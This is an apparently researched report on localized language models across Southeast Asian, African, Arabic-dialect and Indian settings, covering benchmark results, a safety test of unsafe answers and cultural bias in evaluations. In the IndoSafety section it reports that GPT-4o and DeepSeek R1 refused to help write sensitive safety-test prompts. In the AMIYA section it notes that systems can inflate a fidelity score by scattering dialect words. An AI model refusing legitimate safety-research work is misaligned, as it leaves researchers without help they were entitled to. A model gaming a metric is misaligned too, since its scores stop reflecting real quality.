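The models in LoraxBench date from 2025 or earlier, and general models have improved a lot since. Han and colleagues at Google Research tested newer models in 12 Southeast Asian languages on mathematics, science, reading, summarizing and translation. Professional translators produced any test versions that did not already exist. The researchers classed Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino as high-resource and the other eight, including Javanese and Sundanese, as low-resource.

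The best general models perform almost equally well in the high-resource and low-resource groups on mathematics and science. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.5 and 96.4 percent respectively on mathematics, and 86.3 and 86.1 percent on science. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna also had small gaps on both subjects. Performance is less equal on translation from English. On a measure of errors, where lower is better, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 2.4 in the high-resource group and 3.5 in the low-resource group.

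Han and colleagues also tested two generations of SEA-LION and the Gemma models behind them. These are the gaps between the two groups of languages:

| Task | Gemma 2 (9 billion) | SEA-LION v3 (9 billion) | Gemma 3 (27 billion) | SEA-LION v4 (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20.7 | 15.0 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| Science | 7.9 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Reading | 4.6 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Summarizing | 9.2 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
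| Translation errors | 7.7 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

In the older pair, localization raised scores for both groups on every task and narrowed the gap on three of the five. In the newer pair, it changed very little. For example, SEA-LION v4 solved 83.8 percent of the maths problems in the low-resource languages, compared with 83.6 percent for Gemma 3. A stronger starting model may already have most of what this kind of training used to add.

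The groups match majority and minority languages within a country only imperfectly. Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Malay are in the low-resource group, but they are national languages and SEA-LION v3 supported all of them. They could raise the group's average even if scores for Javanese and Sundanese did not improve. The near-equality of the best general models also may not extend to languages like Buginese or Acehnese, which are not among the 12.

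### Unsafe answers

A model that understands a language may still be more likely to give harmful answers in it than in other languages. Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *IndoSafety* with requests that could lead to such answers, including ones about illegal acts, private information or ethnic stereotypes.

They first translated English safety tests into formal Indonesian and adapted the details, for example by replacing social security numbers with Indonesian identity numbers. They then wrote 321 prompts on Indonesian subjects, such as local religions and disputed history, and used Alibaba's QwQ-32B to expand these to 1,042, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 refused to help with such sensitive material. The researchers checked QwQ-32B's prompts by hand.

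The researchers selected 500 of the resulting 2,514 prompts and machine-translated them into colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers corrected the translations. GPT-4o judged each answer by responding to yes-or-no questions about it. The ten models included those in the table below, Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers. Gaps mark varieties the researchers did not test on a model, usually because they considered that the model did not support them.

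| Model | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese | Minangkabau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 4.4 | 4.8 | – | – | – |
| Sahabat-AI | 13.6 | 19.8 | 26.6 | 34.8 | – |
| SEA-LION v3 | 11.0 | 14.0 | 25.0 | 25.8 | – |
| SeaLLMs v3 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 14.0 | – | – |
| Sailor2 | 40.2 | 32.8 | 39.2 | 35.6 | – |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 19.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7.2 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 9.6 |

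Sahabat-AI did well at understanding Sundanese on LoraxBench, but it gave unsafe answers more than twice as often in Sundanese as in formal Indonesian. GPT-4o was nearly as safe in Javanese and Sundanese as in Indonesian, but about twice as likely to give an unsafe answer in Minangkabau.

Sahabat-AI was about three times as likely as Gemma 2 to answer unsafely in formal Indonesian and about four times as likely in colloquial Indonesian. Continued training may have weakened the safeguards that Google had trained into Gemma. There are no Javanese or Sundanese results for Gemma 2, so we cannot tell how localization changed the gap between Indonesian and those languages.

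The same comparison isn't possible for SEA-LION, because Azmi and colleagues describe the model in one place as the 9-billion-parameter version and in another as the version built on Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 19.8 percent of the formal Indonesian prompts, so SEA-LION was either much safer or much less safe than its starting model, depending on which version they tested.

Azmi and colleagues then tried to fix Sailor2, the least safe model. They fine-tuned it on 2,014 other prompts, all in formal Indonesian, paired with safe answers from GPT-4o. These are its unsafe answers to the 500 test prompts in each variety:

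| | Formal Indonesian | Colloquial Indonesian | Javanese | Sundanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 201 | 164 | 196 | 178 |
| After | 35 | 29 | 45 | 45 |

Training in formal Indonesian alone therefore made the model much safer in Javanese and Sundanese, though formal Indonesian benefited most. Before the fine-tuning, Sailor2 gave slightly more unsafe answers in formal Indonesian than in either local language, and afterwards it gave slightly fewer. Its scores on six general Indonesian tests fell by less than a point or rose slightly. The researchers did not check whether it had also started refusing harmless requests. They left out Minangkabau, whose speakers have the least coverage, because Sailor2 does not support it, so nobody knows whether the fix works in that language.

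In this test, "unsafe" answers include some that go against Indonesian national norms, such as those that encourage a region to separate from Indonesia or misuse Pancasila, the state philosophy, to justify harm. Some people in regions with independence movements would dispute the rule on separatism, so not everyone would consider a lower rate of unsafe answers an improvement.

### Uganda and Nigeria

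Developers in Indonesia have added local languages a few at a time, whereas the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI tried to cover nearly all of Uganda's 40 or so languages at once. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team adapted Alibaba's Qwen 3 for this purpose. Many of the languages have little text online, so the team scanned out-of-print books, transcribed radio programmes and used Bible translations, some of which were in archaic language.

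They tested translation to and from English in 31 of the languages, scoring the output from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched a human translation. Qwen 3, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 0.192. The Sunflower model of the same size scored 0.435 translating into English and 0.357 translating from English. It beat every other model in the comparison, including general ones, in 24 of the 31 languages.

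When Akera and colleagues asked in Acholi how to apply for a passport, a smaller Sunflower model described where to go, while ChatGPT answered as if the question were about distances. This is one chosen example, but Sunflower also did better on translation scores. Localization can make a very large difference for languages that the starting model handles poorly. The averages don't show whether the smallest languages gained as much as Luganda, the largest.

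Akera and colleagues argue that a local team can notice mistakes sooner and find material that a distant company would miss. They also argue that training a model on one language improves its performance in related languages. Sahabat-AI's improvement in Madurese suggests this too.

Good coverage of a language doesn't give a model knowledge about the people who speak it. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about Nigerian population and health statistics in five languages. One of them, N-ATLaS, is a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for Nigerian languages. It answered 15 percent of the questions correctly in English, 12 in Hausa, 11 in Nigerian Pidgin, 8 in Yorùbá and 6 in Igbo.

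Its developers used about 200,000 training examples each for Hausa, Yorùbá and Igbo, and their human evaluators rated its Igbo above its Yorùbá. Equal data and fluent writing did not produce equal accuracy, although Hausa and Igbo were only six questions apart. Afolabi and colleagues did not test Llama 3, so the scores can't show whether localization widened the gap.

Even the best general models answered at most 31 percent of questions correctly in any of the languages. Letting the models answer in English when asked in a Nigerian language changed their average accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, which suggests that they mostly lacked the facts rather than the ability to express them in that language.

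## How do Arabic models treat speakers of dialect?

People across the Arab world grow up speaking a local dialect and learn at school the dominant form of Arabic, Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), which is the shared language of books, news and official writing. Language models understand the dialects almost as well as MSA, but they often reply in MSA when someone writes in dialect or asks for a particular dialect. Localized models differ widely in how often they do this, and the ones that understand dialect best are not always the ones that can write it.

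### One standard, many dialects

*AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of Arabic speakers at 420 million and cites an estimate that Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are about as mutually intelligible as Spanish and Romanian. The Modern Standard Arabic, Egyptian and Jordanian versions of one of its example sentences, "I want to tell you something very good", have no words in common.

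People with less schooling tend to know Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) less well, so a model that works best in MSA is most useful to people who already have advantages. Even someone fluent in MSA may find it strange to get a formal answer to a casual message.

An Arabic model can favour Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) over the dialects, or some dialects over others, so there are two gaps to measure. Egyptian and Moroccan are useful for comparing dialects because each has tens of millions of speakers, but Moroccan shares less vocabulary with MSA.

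### Exam questions in five dialects

*DIALECTALARABICMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025) tests understanding with 3,135 multiple-choice questions on 32 subjects, from algebra to world religions. Native and near-native speakers translated the questions into five dialects from a corrected version of MMLU, a widely used English exam for language models. The test also has MSA and English versions. Because every version has the same questions, a lower score in one suggests that the model has trouble with the language rather than the subject.

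They gave the exam to 19 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Some were general models, such as Gemma 3, and others were localized models, including Jais from the United Arab Emirates, ALLaM from Saudi Arabia and Fanar from Qatar. The table shows average accuracy (guessing would score 25 percent) and how much vocabulary each dialect shares with MSA. Shared vocabulary is the number of words found in both versions of the exam divided by the number found in either.

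| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Vocabulary shared with MSA |
|---|---|---|
| English | 62.8 | – |
| MSA | 51.9 | – |
| Emirati | 49.8 | 0.61 |
| Egyptian | 48.9 | 0.59 |
| Saudi | 48.2 | 0.70 |
| Syrian | 46.6 | 0.51 |
| Moroccan | 45.0 | 0.41 |

The models averaged 47.7 percent in the dialects, about 4 points lower than in MSA, and every model did worse in every dialect than in MSA. The drop from English to MSA was much larger, at nearly 11 points. Two general models account for a lot of that drop. Qwen3 fell from 65.5 percent in English to 31.2 in MSA, and Mistral fell from 62.8 to 38.0.

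Models scored lowest in Moroccan Arabic, which shares the least vocabulary with MSA. The pattern was similar in Indonesia, where models did better in languages close to Indonesian. But Saudi Arabic, the closest to MSA of the dialects in this exam, ranked only third among them.

The exam may understate the gap in everyday conversation. Its subjects are full of technical vocabulary, and the translators were told to keep MSA terms where a speaker would naturally use them. In an earlier comparison based on travel phrases, Saudi Arabic was much further from MSA than it is in the exam.

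Altakrori and colleagues translated dialect into English and then into MSA before giving it to the models. Average accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, which could be chance. Translating only into English raised it by 5.6 points. Qwen3 and Mistral, the two models that were much better in English, gained the most. The other 17 gained about 3.6 points on average, though ALLaM gained only 1.3.

Telling the models which dialect a question was in made them less accurate, by about 2 points on average. Most could not identify the dialect themselves. When asked to choose between the five dialects and MSA, they recognized 60.2 percent of the MSA questions but only 18.4 percent of the dialect ones, barely better than guessing. So a model can often answer a question in Syrian Arabic without being able to identify the dialect.

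### Gemma 3 and Nile-Chat

Nile-Chat is a model for Egyptian Arabic that comes in two sizes, both close to sizes of Google's Gemma 3. Altakrori and colleagues tested both families but did not name Nile-Chat's starting model. If it was Gemma 3, as the sizes suggest, their scores offer a before-and-after test of localization:

| Model | MSA | Dialect average | Gap | Egyptian | Moroccan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
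| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 62.6 | 58.7 | 3.9 | 61.5 | 54.3 | 7.2 |
| Nile-Chat (12 billion) | 63.8 | 59.9 | 3.9 | 61.9 | 55.8 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 44.1 | 39.8 | 4.3 | 41.0 | 36.4 | 4.6 |
| Nile-Chat (4 billion) | 49.5 | 46.2 | 3.3 | 48.3 | 42.4 | 5.9 |

Nile-Chat scored higher than Gemma 3 in MSA and in all five dialects at both model sizes. At the larger size, its lead was the same in MSA as in the dialects as a group, so the gap between MSA and the dialects was 3.9 points for both models. Its lead was only 0.4 points in Egyptian but 1.5 in Moroccan, which is odd for an Egyptian model. At the smaller size, its lead was slightly larger in the dialects than in MSA, and larger in Egyptian than in Moroccan.

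None of the gaps changed by much more than a point, and a change that small could be chance with 3,135 questions. The smaller Nile-Chat also beat the smaller Gemma by 4.7 points in English, so much of its improvement was probably unrelated to Arabic. On these scores, localization neither favoured MSA nor clearly favoured Egyptian.

The result changes when the prompt names the dialect. The larger Gemma 3 then scored 9.9 points lower on average across the dialects, and 16.3 points lower in Syrian, while the larger Nile-Chat scored only 2.3 points lower on average. Naming MSA in the prompt made almost no difference to either model. With the variety named, the gap between MSA and the dialects was therefore 14.1 points for Gemma 3 and 6.3 for Nile-Chat. The smaller versions show the same pattern, with gaps of 11.7 and 5.3. Localization thus appears to halve the gap when the prompt names the variety,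 but to leave it unchanged otherwise. Nobody has explained why naming the dialect affects Gemma so much.

The gap was 3.9 points for the larger Gemma 3 and slightly larger for the best-known models from the Gulf, at 4.3 points for ALLaM, 5.0 for the largest Jais and 5.1 for Fanar. The comparison leaves out the Gulf models' starting models, so it doesn't show that localization widened the gap. Altakrori and colleagues decline to rank individual models because developers publish too little about how they trained them.

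Training data in a particular dialect seems to help. NileChat-3B, an unrelated model with a similar name, comes from a team that focused on Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. It scored only 1.5 points higher in Egyptian than in Moroccan, while the average gap across all the models was 3.9 points.

### Measuring whether a model writes in dialect

A multiple-choice exam measures only understanding, but someone chatting with a model also needs replies in a suitable form of Arabic. One AL-QASIDA researcher, writing to ChatGPT in Egyptian Arabic, needed 14 turns of conversation to get an answer in Egyptian.

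Robinson and colleagues measured this with a fidelity score, which combines the results of two automatic classifiers. One estimates how dialectal a text is, from 0 for pure MSA to 1 for fully dialectal. The other estimates the probability that it comes from a given country. The score multiplies them:

fidelity = P(the text is dialectal) × P(the text is from the right country)

If a user asks for Egyptian Arabic and the classifiers give the reply 0.8 for being dialectal and 0.5 for being Egyptian, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 percent. A reply in pure MSA scores 0 regardless of the second classifier's estimate.

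The country estimate is the weaker part, because neighbouring dialects overlap. A sentence can be valid Syrian, Jordanian and Palestinian Arabic at once, so a classifier may label it Jordanian when the user wanted Syrian. In one earlier study, 66 percent of a classifier's apparent mistakes were not mistakes. Robinson and colleagues therefore also calculated a version that accepts any country in the right region.

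One study tested nine models in the dialects of eight countries, from Morocco to Kuwait. Some prompts were in dialect, and others asked in English for a reply in a particular dialect. Almost all the scores for prompts in dialect were below 50 percent. For requests in English, only GPT-4o scored above 13 percent, and only in half of the dialects. Most failures were replies in Modern Standard Arabic, not in the wrong dialect.

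The models understood dialect better than they wrote it. They translated from dialect into English better than from English into dialect. Native speakers of Egyptian and Syrian Arabic rated samples from two of the models. They found that the replies were fluent and usually did what the user asked, but were mostly not in the right dialect. Writing in dialect did not noticeably reduce the models' fluency. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could write dialect but defaulted to Modern Standard Arabic.

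Some models did better before post-training, which Robinson and colleagues suspect pushes models towards MSA. Before post-training, Cohere's Command R+ was more likely to match the user's dialect, but it was also much worse at following instructions, and some of the apparent matches came from repeating the user's words. Llama 3.1 did well both before and after post-training. Putting five example exchanges in dialect into the prompt also raised Command R+'s scores. This is easy for developers to do, but most users would not think of it.

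The two localized models in the study did badly. SILMA led a public ranking of Arabic models at the time, but it had the lowest fidelity of the nine models on prompts in dialect. A model could therefore top the ranking while hardly ever answering in dialect.

### Training models to write in dialect

These scores date from 2024, and researchers have since trained models specifically to write in dialect. *AMIYA Shared Task* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to do this for Moroccan, Egyptian, Palestinian, Syrian and Saudi Arabic. Six teams entered 45 systems, nearly all trained only on data the organizers supplied.

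A team from the National University of Singapore used preference tuning. It trained one program to recognize dialects and another to translate between them. When a model's answer was in the right dialect, the team marked it as a good example. Otherwise it marked the answer as bad and used a translation into the right dialect as the good one. The team's main entry started from the version of Llama 3.1 that the organizers used as their baseline, which makes a before-and-after comparison possible. These are the fidelity scores, in percent:

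| | Moroccan | Egyptian | Palestinian | Syrian | Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 10.2 | 11.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 after the Singapore team's training | 70.1 | 62.9 | 12.2 | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| Best entry from any team | 70.1 | 62.9 | 13.3 | 38.9 | 46.4 |

Fidelity rose in all five dialects, but by far the most in Moroccan and Egyptian. The gap between Egyptian and Syrian grew from 9.8 points to 52.7. Moroccan gained the most even though models understand it worst, possibly because the organizers supplied much more Moroccan text than Syrian. The classifier may also score Palestinian too low, since Palestinian is easy to confuse with neighbouring dialects. Human raters judged the best Palestinian entry almost as fluent as the best Egyptian one.

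High fidelity turned out to be a poor guide to quality. For each team's main entry, a native speaker rated 100 answers per dialect for fluency, from 1 to 5, and for whether they did what the user asked, from 1 to 3. Here are the Moroccan results:

| Team | Fidelity (%) | Fluency (1–5) | Followed the request (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National University of Singapore | 70.1 | 1.43 | 1.40 |
| Maastricht University | 67.9 | 3.37 | 1.97 |
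| MBZUAI (Abu Dhabi) | 56.9 | 3.20 | 2.04 |
| Aladdin-FTI | 37.8 | 3.15 | 1.78 |

The system with the highest fidelity gave the least fluent answers. It had learned to use Moroccan words but often strung them together without making sense. It also translated worse than the original Llama. Robinson and colleagues warn that a system can score well on fidelity by scattering dialect words through an answer or copying the user's prompt.

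Even the more fluent systems lacked everyday knowledge. When asked in Syrian Arabic about *sfiha*, a well-known Levantine dish, two systems took the word to mean a tectonic plate, and one of them gave the plate's area in square kilometres.

The Abu Dhabi team did best overall, with the top human ratings in every dialect except for fluency in Moroccan. *MBZUAI at AMIYA Shared Task 2026* (Gaber, Allam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the 12 starting models the team tried, the best was ALLaM for Egyptian, Llama for Moroccan and Palestinian, and Cohere's multilingual Aya for Saudi and Syrian. So a model already specialized in Arabic was best for only one of the five dialects, and the Saudi model, ALLaM, was not the best for Saudi Arabic.

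### Conversations from 13 countries

The AMIYA entries were small open models, and larger commercial models do better. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on 3,471 short conversations from 13 countries, each in MSA and in the local dialect. GPT models drafted the conversations in MSA, and native speakers from each country corrected them and translated them into dialect. The conversations reflect each country's own customs rather than a single Arab culture.

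In one task, the model chooses the most fitting of three replies. For example, in a conversation about a wedding in the Emirates, someone asks what a guest was doing with an incense burner. The right answer is that he was perfuming the other guests, and the wrong ones are that he was disinfecting them or putting on a traditional performance. In another task, the model writes the next line in a dialect named in the prompt, and a program called GlotLID checks which dialect it used. The table gives results in percent, and guessing would score 33 on the first task.

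| Model | Right reply, MSA conversation | Right reply, dialect conversation | Wrote in the requested dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 | 93.9 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 67.1 | 60.9 | 16.4 |
| SILMA (9 billion) | 78.3 | 71.6 | 7.8 |
| Hala (9 billion) | 77.9 | 73.3 | 1.6 |
| Jais 2 (8 billion) | 74.0 | 71.0 | 20.8 |
| ALLaM (7 billion) | 41.8 | 39.8 | 36.3 |

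GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, since replaced by newer models, chose the right reply in these conversations about as often in dialect as in MSA. Among the smaller models, the localized SILMA and Hala did much better than the general model Gemma 2 in both varieties, but their gaps between MSA and dialect were about the same size as Gemma 2's.

Hala was the best of the small models at understanding dialect but the worst in the table at writing it. ALLaM did poorly at choosing replies, though its score rose when the prompt named the country. But it wrote in the requested dialect far more often than any other small model. A test of understanding alone would have ranked Hala above ALLaM, which is the wrong order for a user who wants answers in dialect.

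The scores of about 50 percent for the leading models are probably too low, because GlotLID's labels don't match the countries in the data well. For Libya, Sudan, the Emirates and Yemen, the best model of each type scored zero, even when its replies were clearly colloquial. When Al Kautsar and colleagues required only the right region, GPT-5 scored between 60.9 percent in the Gulf and 92.9 percent in North Africa. For Algeria alone it scored 4.5 percent, which suggests that GlotLID assigned its Algerian replies to neighbouring countries. GPT-5 usually wrote in a dialect from roughly the right area, but a Yemeni may not be satisfied with a reply in Saudi Arabic.

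With small models, the gap between MSA and dialect was largest for Moroccans. On conversations about specifically Moroccan customs, Gemma 2 chose the right reply 72.8 percent of the time in MSA and 48.5 percent in Moroccan. Hala's score fell less, from 85.4 to 73.8 percent. For Egyptian customs, Gemma 2 scored about 10 points lower in dialect than in MSA, and Hala 2 points lower. So in these conversations, people writing in Moroccan benefited less from the models' knowledge of Morocco than people writing in MSA.

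Al Kautsar and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 2 to continue the conversations. When asked to write in Moroccan, the model then did so 56.3 percent of the time, up from 18.2, but its rate for Egyptian fell from 68.2 to 50.6 percent. The average across all 13 countries rose only from 16.4 to 17.0 percent, so the training mostly changed which dialects the model could write. In the Singapore team's result, by contrast, Egyptian and Syrian both improved and the gap between them widened.

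### Translation into and out of dialect

A localized model can match a strong general one if it is large and its developers include enough dialect in its training data. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, compared general and localized models on everyday sentences in MSA and the dialects of 15 countries. One localized model, Jais-2-70B, has 70 billion parameters, and they describe it as trained on substantial dialect data.

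Jais-2-70B had the highest scores on every test set when translating from Arabic into English. From English into Arabic, it came a close second to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with an average rank of 2.9 against 2.1. This ranking only partly supports Jon and colleagues' claim that models trained on a lot of dialect data outperform general ones, and GPT-4.1-mini was far from the strongest general model available in 2026. Size also matters, as the 8-billion-parameter version of Jais 2 had an average rank of 7.8, behind the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 at 5.3.

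They also rated 100 Egyptian translations from each of four models by hand, scoring accuracy and dialect separately out of 100:

| Model | Accuracy | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Jais-2-70B | 94.6 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| Command R | 93.4 | 86.8 |
| EuroLLM | 93.0 | 36.4 |

All four conveyed the meaning about equally well. EuroLLM, built mainly for European languages, was nearly as accurate as Jais but mostly wrote something other than Egyptian. The sentences come from a public collection that may have been in some models' training data, so all these scores could be too high.

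GPT-4.1-mini's output was much closer to human dialect translations when the prompt named the dialect. On a scale of 0 to 100, its overlap with human translations into Egyptian was 6.0 when the prompt asked only for "Arabic" and 23.6 when it asked for Egyptian Arabic. For Moroccan, the score rose from 3.2 to 10.6. For MSA, it was about 16.5 either way, so the model was evidently treating "Arabic" as a request for MSA. This kind of instruction therefore helps a lot when the model has to write, even though it lowered scores on the multiple-choice exam.

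Tools for scoring translations can also favour MSA. Jon and colleagues found that COMET, a widely used scoring program, gave higher scores to translations in MSA than to those in the requested dialect, even when it had a correct dialect translation for comparison. A team that used COMET to choose between versions of its model could therefore release the one that wrote the least dialect.

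## Whose customs are presented as the culture of a whole country?

When people ask about "Indian" or "Arab" customs, language models often describe those of one region as if everyone shared them. The clearest measurements come from general models answering questions about India. Most of the evidence on localized models concerns the tests developers use to judge them. Some of these tests treat the customs of the Gulf or Jakarta as the right answer for a much larger population.

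### Customs in five regions of India

In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) studied how much everyday life differs across India and which regions models treat as typical. With help from GPT-4, they wrote 611 questions on subjects such as food, festivals, gifts, school and traffic. Through Prolific, a website for recruiting paid study participants, they found five people from each of five regions who had lived there most of their lives. All 25 answered every question in their own words.

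A region had an agreed answer only if at least four of its five participants said the same thing. All five regions had an agreed answer to 132 of the questions, and the answer was the same in every region for 52 of those (39.4 percent). Agreement was highest on traffic and lowest on festivals. For example, participants in the North, West and Central regions said shops usually offer discounts around Diwali. Those in the South added the harvest festival Pongal, and those in the East named Durga Puja instead.

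The 39.4 percent figure may make India look more divided than it is. Any two regions agreed on 60 to 68 percent of the questions both had answers to, and the researchers counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers. On the other hand, Prolific tends to attract English speakers who are often online, and they may have more in common with each other than Indians in general do. Five people are also very few to represent a region.

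The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Grok-4 Fast, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-VL. All eight are general models and none comes from an Indian developer, so the results cannot show what localizing a model for India would change.

In one task, each question named a region, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" The models gave fully correct answers only 13.4 to 20.9 percent of the time and wrong answers 10.6 to 17.8 percent of the time. The rest were partly right. The researchers examined 100 of these partly right answers from Claude and found that the only fault in 89 was extra detail, which the grading rules penalized even when it was true. Scores differed by only 3 to 5 points between regions, so the models did about equally well for each region when the question named it.

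The other task did not name a region. It used 79 questions to which the regions had given at least three different answers. The models saw those answers without labels and had to pick the most appropriate one for India. Each model answered every question 30 times, with the options in a different order each time. Regions that shared an answer split the credit for it. A model that favoured no region would give each one about 20 percent of the credit.

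| Region | Lowest and highest share among the eight models (%) | Average share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Central | 24.7–28.8 | 26.9 |
| North | 22.4–26.1 | 23.7 |
| South | 16.6–19.9 | 18.5 |
| East | 13.3–18.9 | 15.2 |
| West | 12.9–17.7 | 15.0 |

All eight models favoured the Central and North regions. Madhusudan and colleagues report that chance would produce such a pattern less than one time in a thousand, but their calculation treats the 30 repetitions of each question as separate evidence. There were only 79 questions, and Central India's average lead over an even share amounts to five or six of them. The agreement between models somewhat strengthens the finding, but the models answered the same questions and probably learned from much of the same web text.

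The scoring could also make a model look biased when it is picking the most widely shared answer, which is a reasonable thing to do. If the North and Central regions share an answer and the other three each have their own, such a model will choose the shared answer and be scored as favouring those two regions. The North and Central regions agree with each other more often than any other pair, so this may explain part of the result. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the West agrees with both of them almost as often, yet the models chose its answers least.

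### Does Hindi explain the preference?

Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that models favour these two regions because Hindi, their main language, dominates Indian-language text on the web. Other causes they suggest are that tokenizers split text in smaller languages into more tokens, and that Bollywood films spread a picture of India as Hindi-speaking. They did not test these explanations.

One of their sources allows a rough check. Kakwani, Kunchukuttan and colleagues (2020), in *IndicNLPSuite*, compared their own collection of Indian text with OSCAR, a collection drawn from a large public archive of web pages. From their ratios one can estimate how much text OSCAR held in each language, and then compare the totals by region with the models' choices:

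| Region | Languages counted | Web text, in millions of tokens | Choices compared with even choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central and North | Hindi, Punjabi | 970 | 37% more (Central), 21% more (North) |
| South | Tamil, Malayalam, Telugu, Kannada | 520 | 12% fewer |
| East | Bengali, Odia | 430 | 18% fewer |
| West | Marathi, Gujarati | 130 | 27% fewer |

The regions rank in the same order on both measures, which supports the explanation. A newer estimate, in OBDILCI's *WWW state of multilingualism*, also puts Hindi ahead, with 3.77 percent of the world's web pages compared with 1.48 percent for Bengali and 0.58 percent for Marathi.

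But the amount of text in a region's languages only loosely matches how often the models chose that region's answers. The East has more than three times as much text as the West, yet the models chose its answers only slightly more often. Much of the Bengali text comes from Bangladesh, which may be part of the reason. Hindi also can't easily explain why the models preferred Central India to the North, since people speak it widely in both. Bollywood films are in Hindi, but the studios are in Mumbai, in the west. The researchers asked all their questions in English, so the models may have relied more on English pages about India than on Hindi ones. A better test would compare models trained on different amounts of Hindi.

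An Indian developer could train a model on a different mix of languages from the web's. Hindi makes up a little under half of the Indian-language text in OSCAR, by the same estimate, but only about a quarter of the text Kakwani and colleagues collected from news sites in 11 Indian languages. Running the regional test on a model trained on a mix like theirs would show whether the model still treats Hindi-speaking regions as typical.

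### Stories from three traditions

Multiple-choice questions force a model to pick one custom. In *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) instead let two general models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, write freely. Rathore asked them for short pieces from three traditions: the Rajasthani epic of Pabuji, a desert hero who protects cattle; Tamil Sangam poetry, around 2,000 years old; and Bengali folk tales.

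Rathore used a program to convert the 54 resulting texts, and a set of authentic ones in English translation, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. He then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest possible score. On average, the models' texts scored 0.55 to 0.66 for similarity to their own tradition and 0.41 to 0.56 for similarity to the other two, so the models could tell the traditions apart.

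The models' texts from different traditions also resembled one another, with similarity scores of 0.52 to 0.66. Rathore interprets this as partial homogenization, in which the models blend distinct traditions into a more generic Indian story. But Rathore gives no such scores for the authentic texts, so it is hard to tell whether 0.66 is high. Some of the resemblance might also come from style, since any writer might use a similar style for three pieces of the same length.

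Asking in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali lowered the stories' similarity to the authentic texts by 0.11 to 0.27. The method may account for most of this drop, because Rathore compared stories in those languages with English translations, using a program trained mainly on English. Rathore acknowledges that this could exaggerate the drop.

Rathore also summarizes TALES, a larger study by Bhagat and colleagues in which 108 native speakers from 71 parts of India checked 540 stories written by models. They found that 88 percent of the stories misrepresented the culture in at least one way. Errors were more common in languages with less available text and for less prominent regions. Yet the models correctly answered about 77 percent of direct questions in English about the same cultural details, so they often failed to use facts in a story that they could give when asked.

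### One Arab culture or many?

In *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*, Keleg (2025) argues that developers of Arabic models tend to assume that all Arabs share one culture. The makers of the localized models AceGPT, ALLaM and Fanar promote them as better aligned with Arab culture, but researchers in the field rarely define that culture. Keleg accepts that Arabs have a lot in common, including a formal language and, for most, Islam. But some people in Arab countries prefer to identify with the ancient Egyptians or with the Amazigh, the indigenous people of North Africa. The Egyptian Arabic version of Wikipedia's article on Arabs associates the term with the Gulf and the Levant and leaves out Egypt.

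Keleg's main evidence comes from two tests of cultural knowledge. One of them, ACVA (Arabic Cultural Value Alignment), has more than 8,000 statements that a model must mark true or false. Its answer key lists as false the statement that men and women can sit together in cafes in Arabic culture, though they do so in many cafes in Beirut and Tunis. It lists as true the statement that Arabs consider Islam an integral part of their cultural identity. That answer leaves out Arab Christians, who are a significant minority in Lebanon and Egypt, as well as Muslims who don't see their identity that way.

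The other test comes from CIDAR, a collection of requests and answers that speakers of several kinds of Arabic adapted by hand. In a question about what men should wear to a family gathering, the options include a formal shirt and trousers, but the "correct" answer is a jellabiya (a long robe) and ghutra (a headscarf). In another, about what someone used to eat kabsa, a rice dish, the answer is their hand rather than a spoon. Keleg says these answers suit some countries, mostly in the Gulf, and are wrong for others. Keleg picked the examples to illustrate the problem and doesn't estimate how many questions have it.

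Questions like these, like scoring programs that favour MSA, can influence which version of a model developers release. Suppose a test has 100 true-or-false statements, 80 with the same answer in every Arab country and 20 about customs that differ. If the answer key follows Gulf customs, a model that always gives the Gulf answer scores 100, while an equally knowledgeable model that gives the opposite, Moroccan answer to those 20 scores 80. A model that answers those 20 with "it depends on the country" also scores 80, because only "true" or "false" can be marked correct. The developers would release the first model and might sincerely report that it understands Arab culture best.

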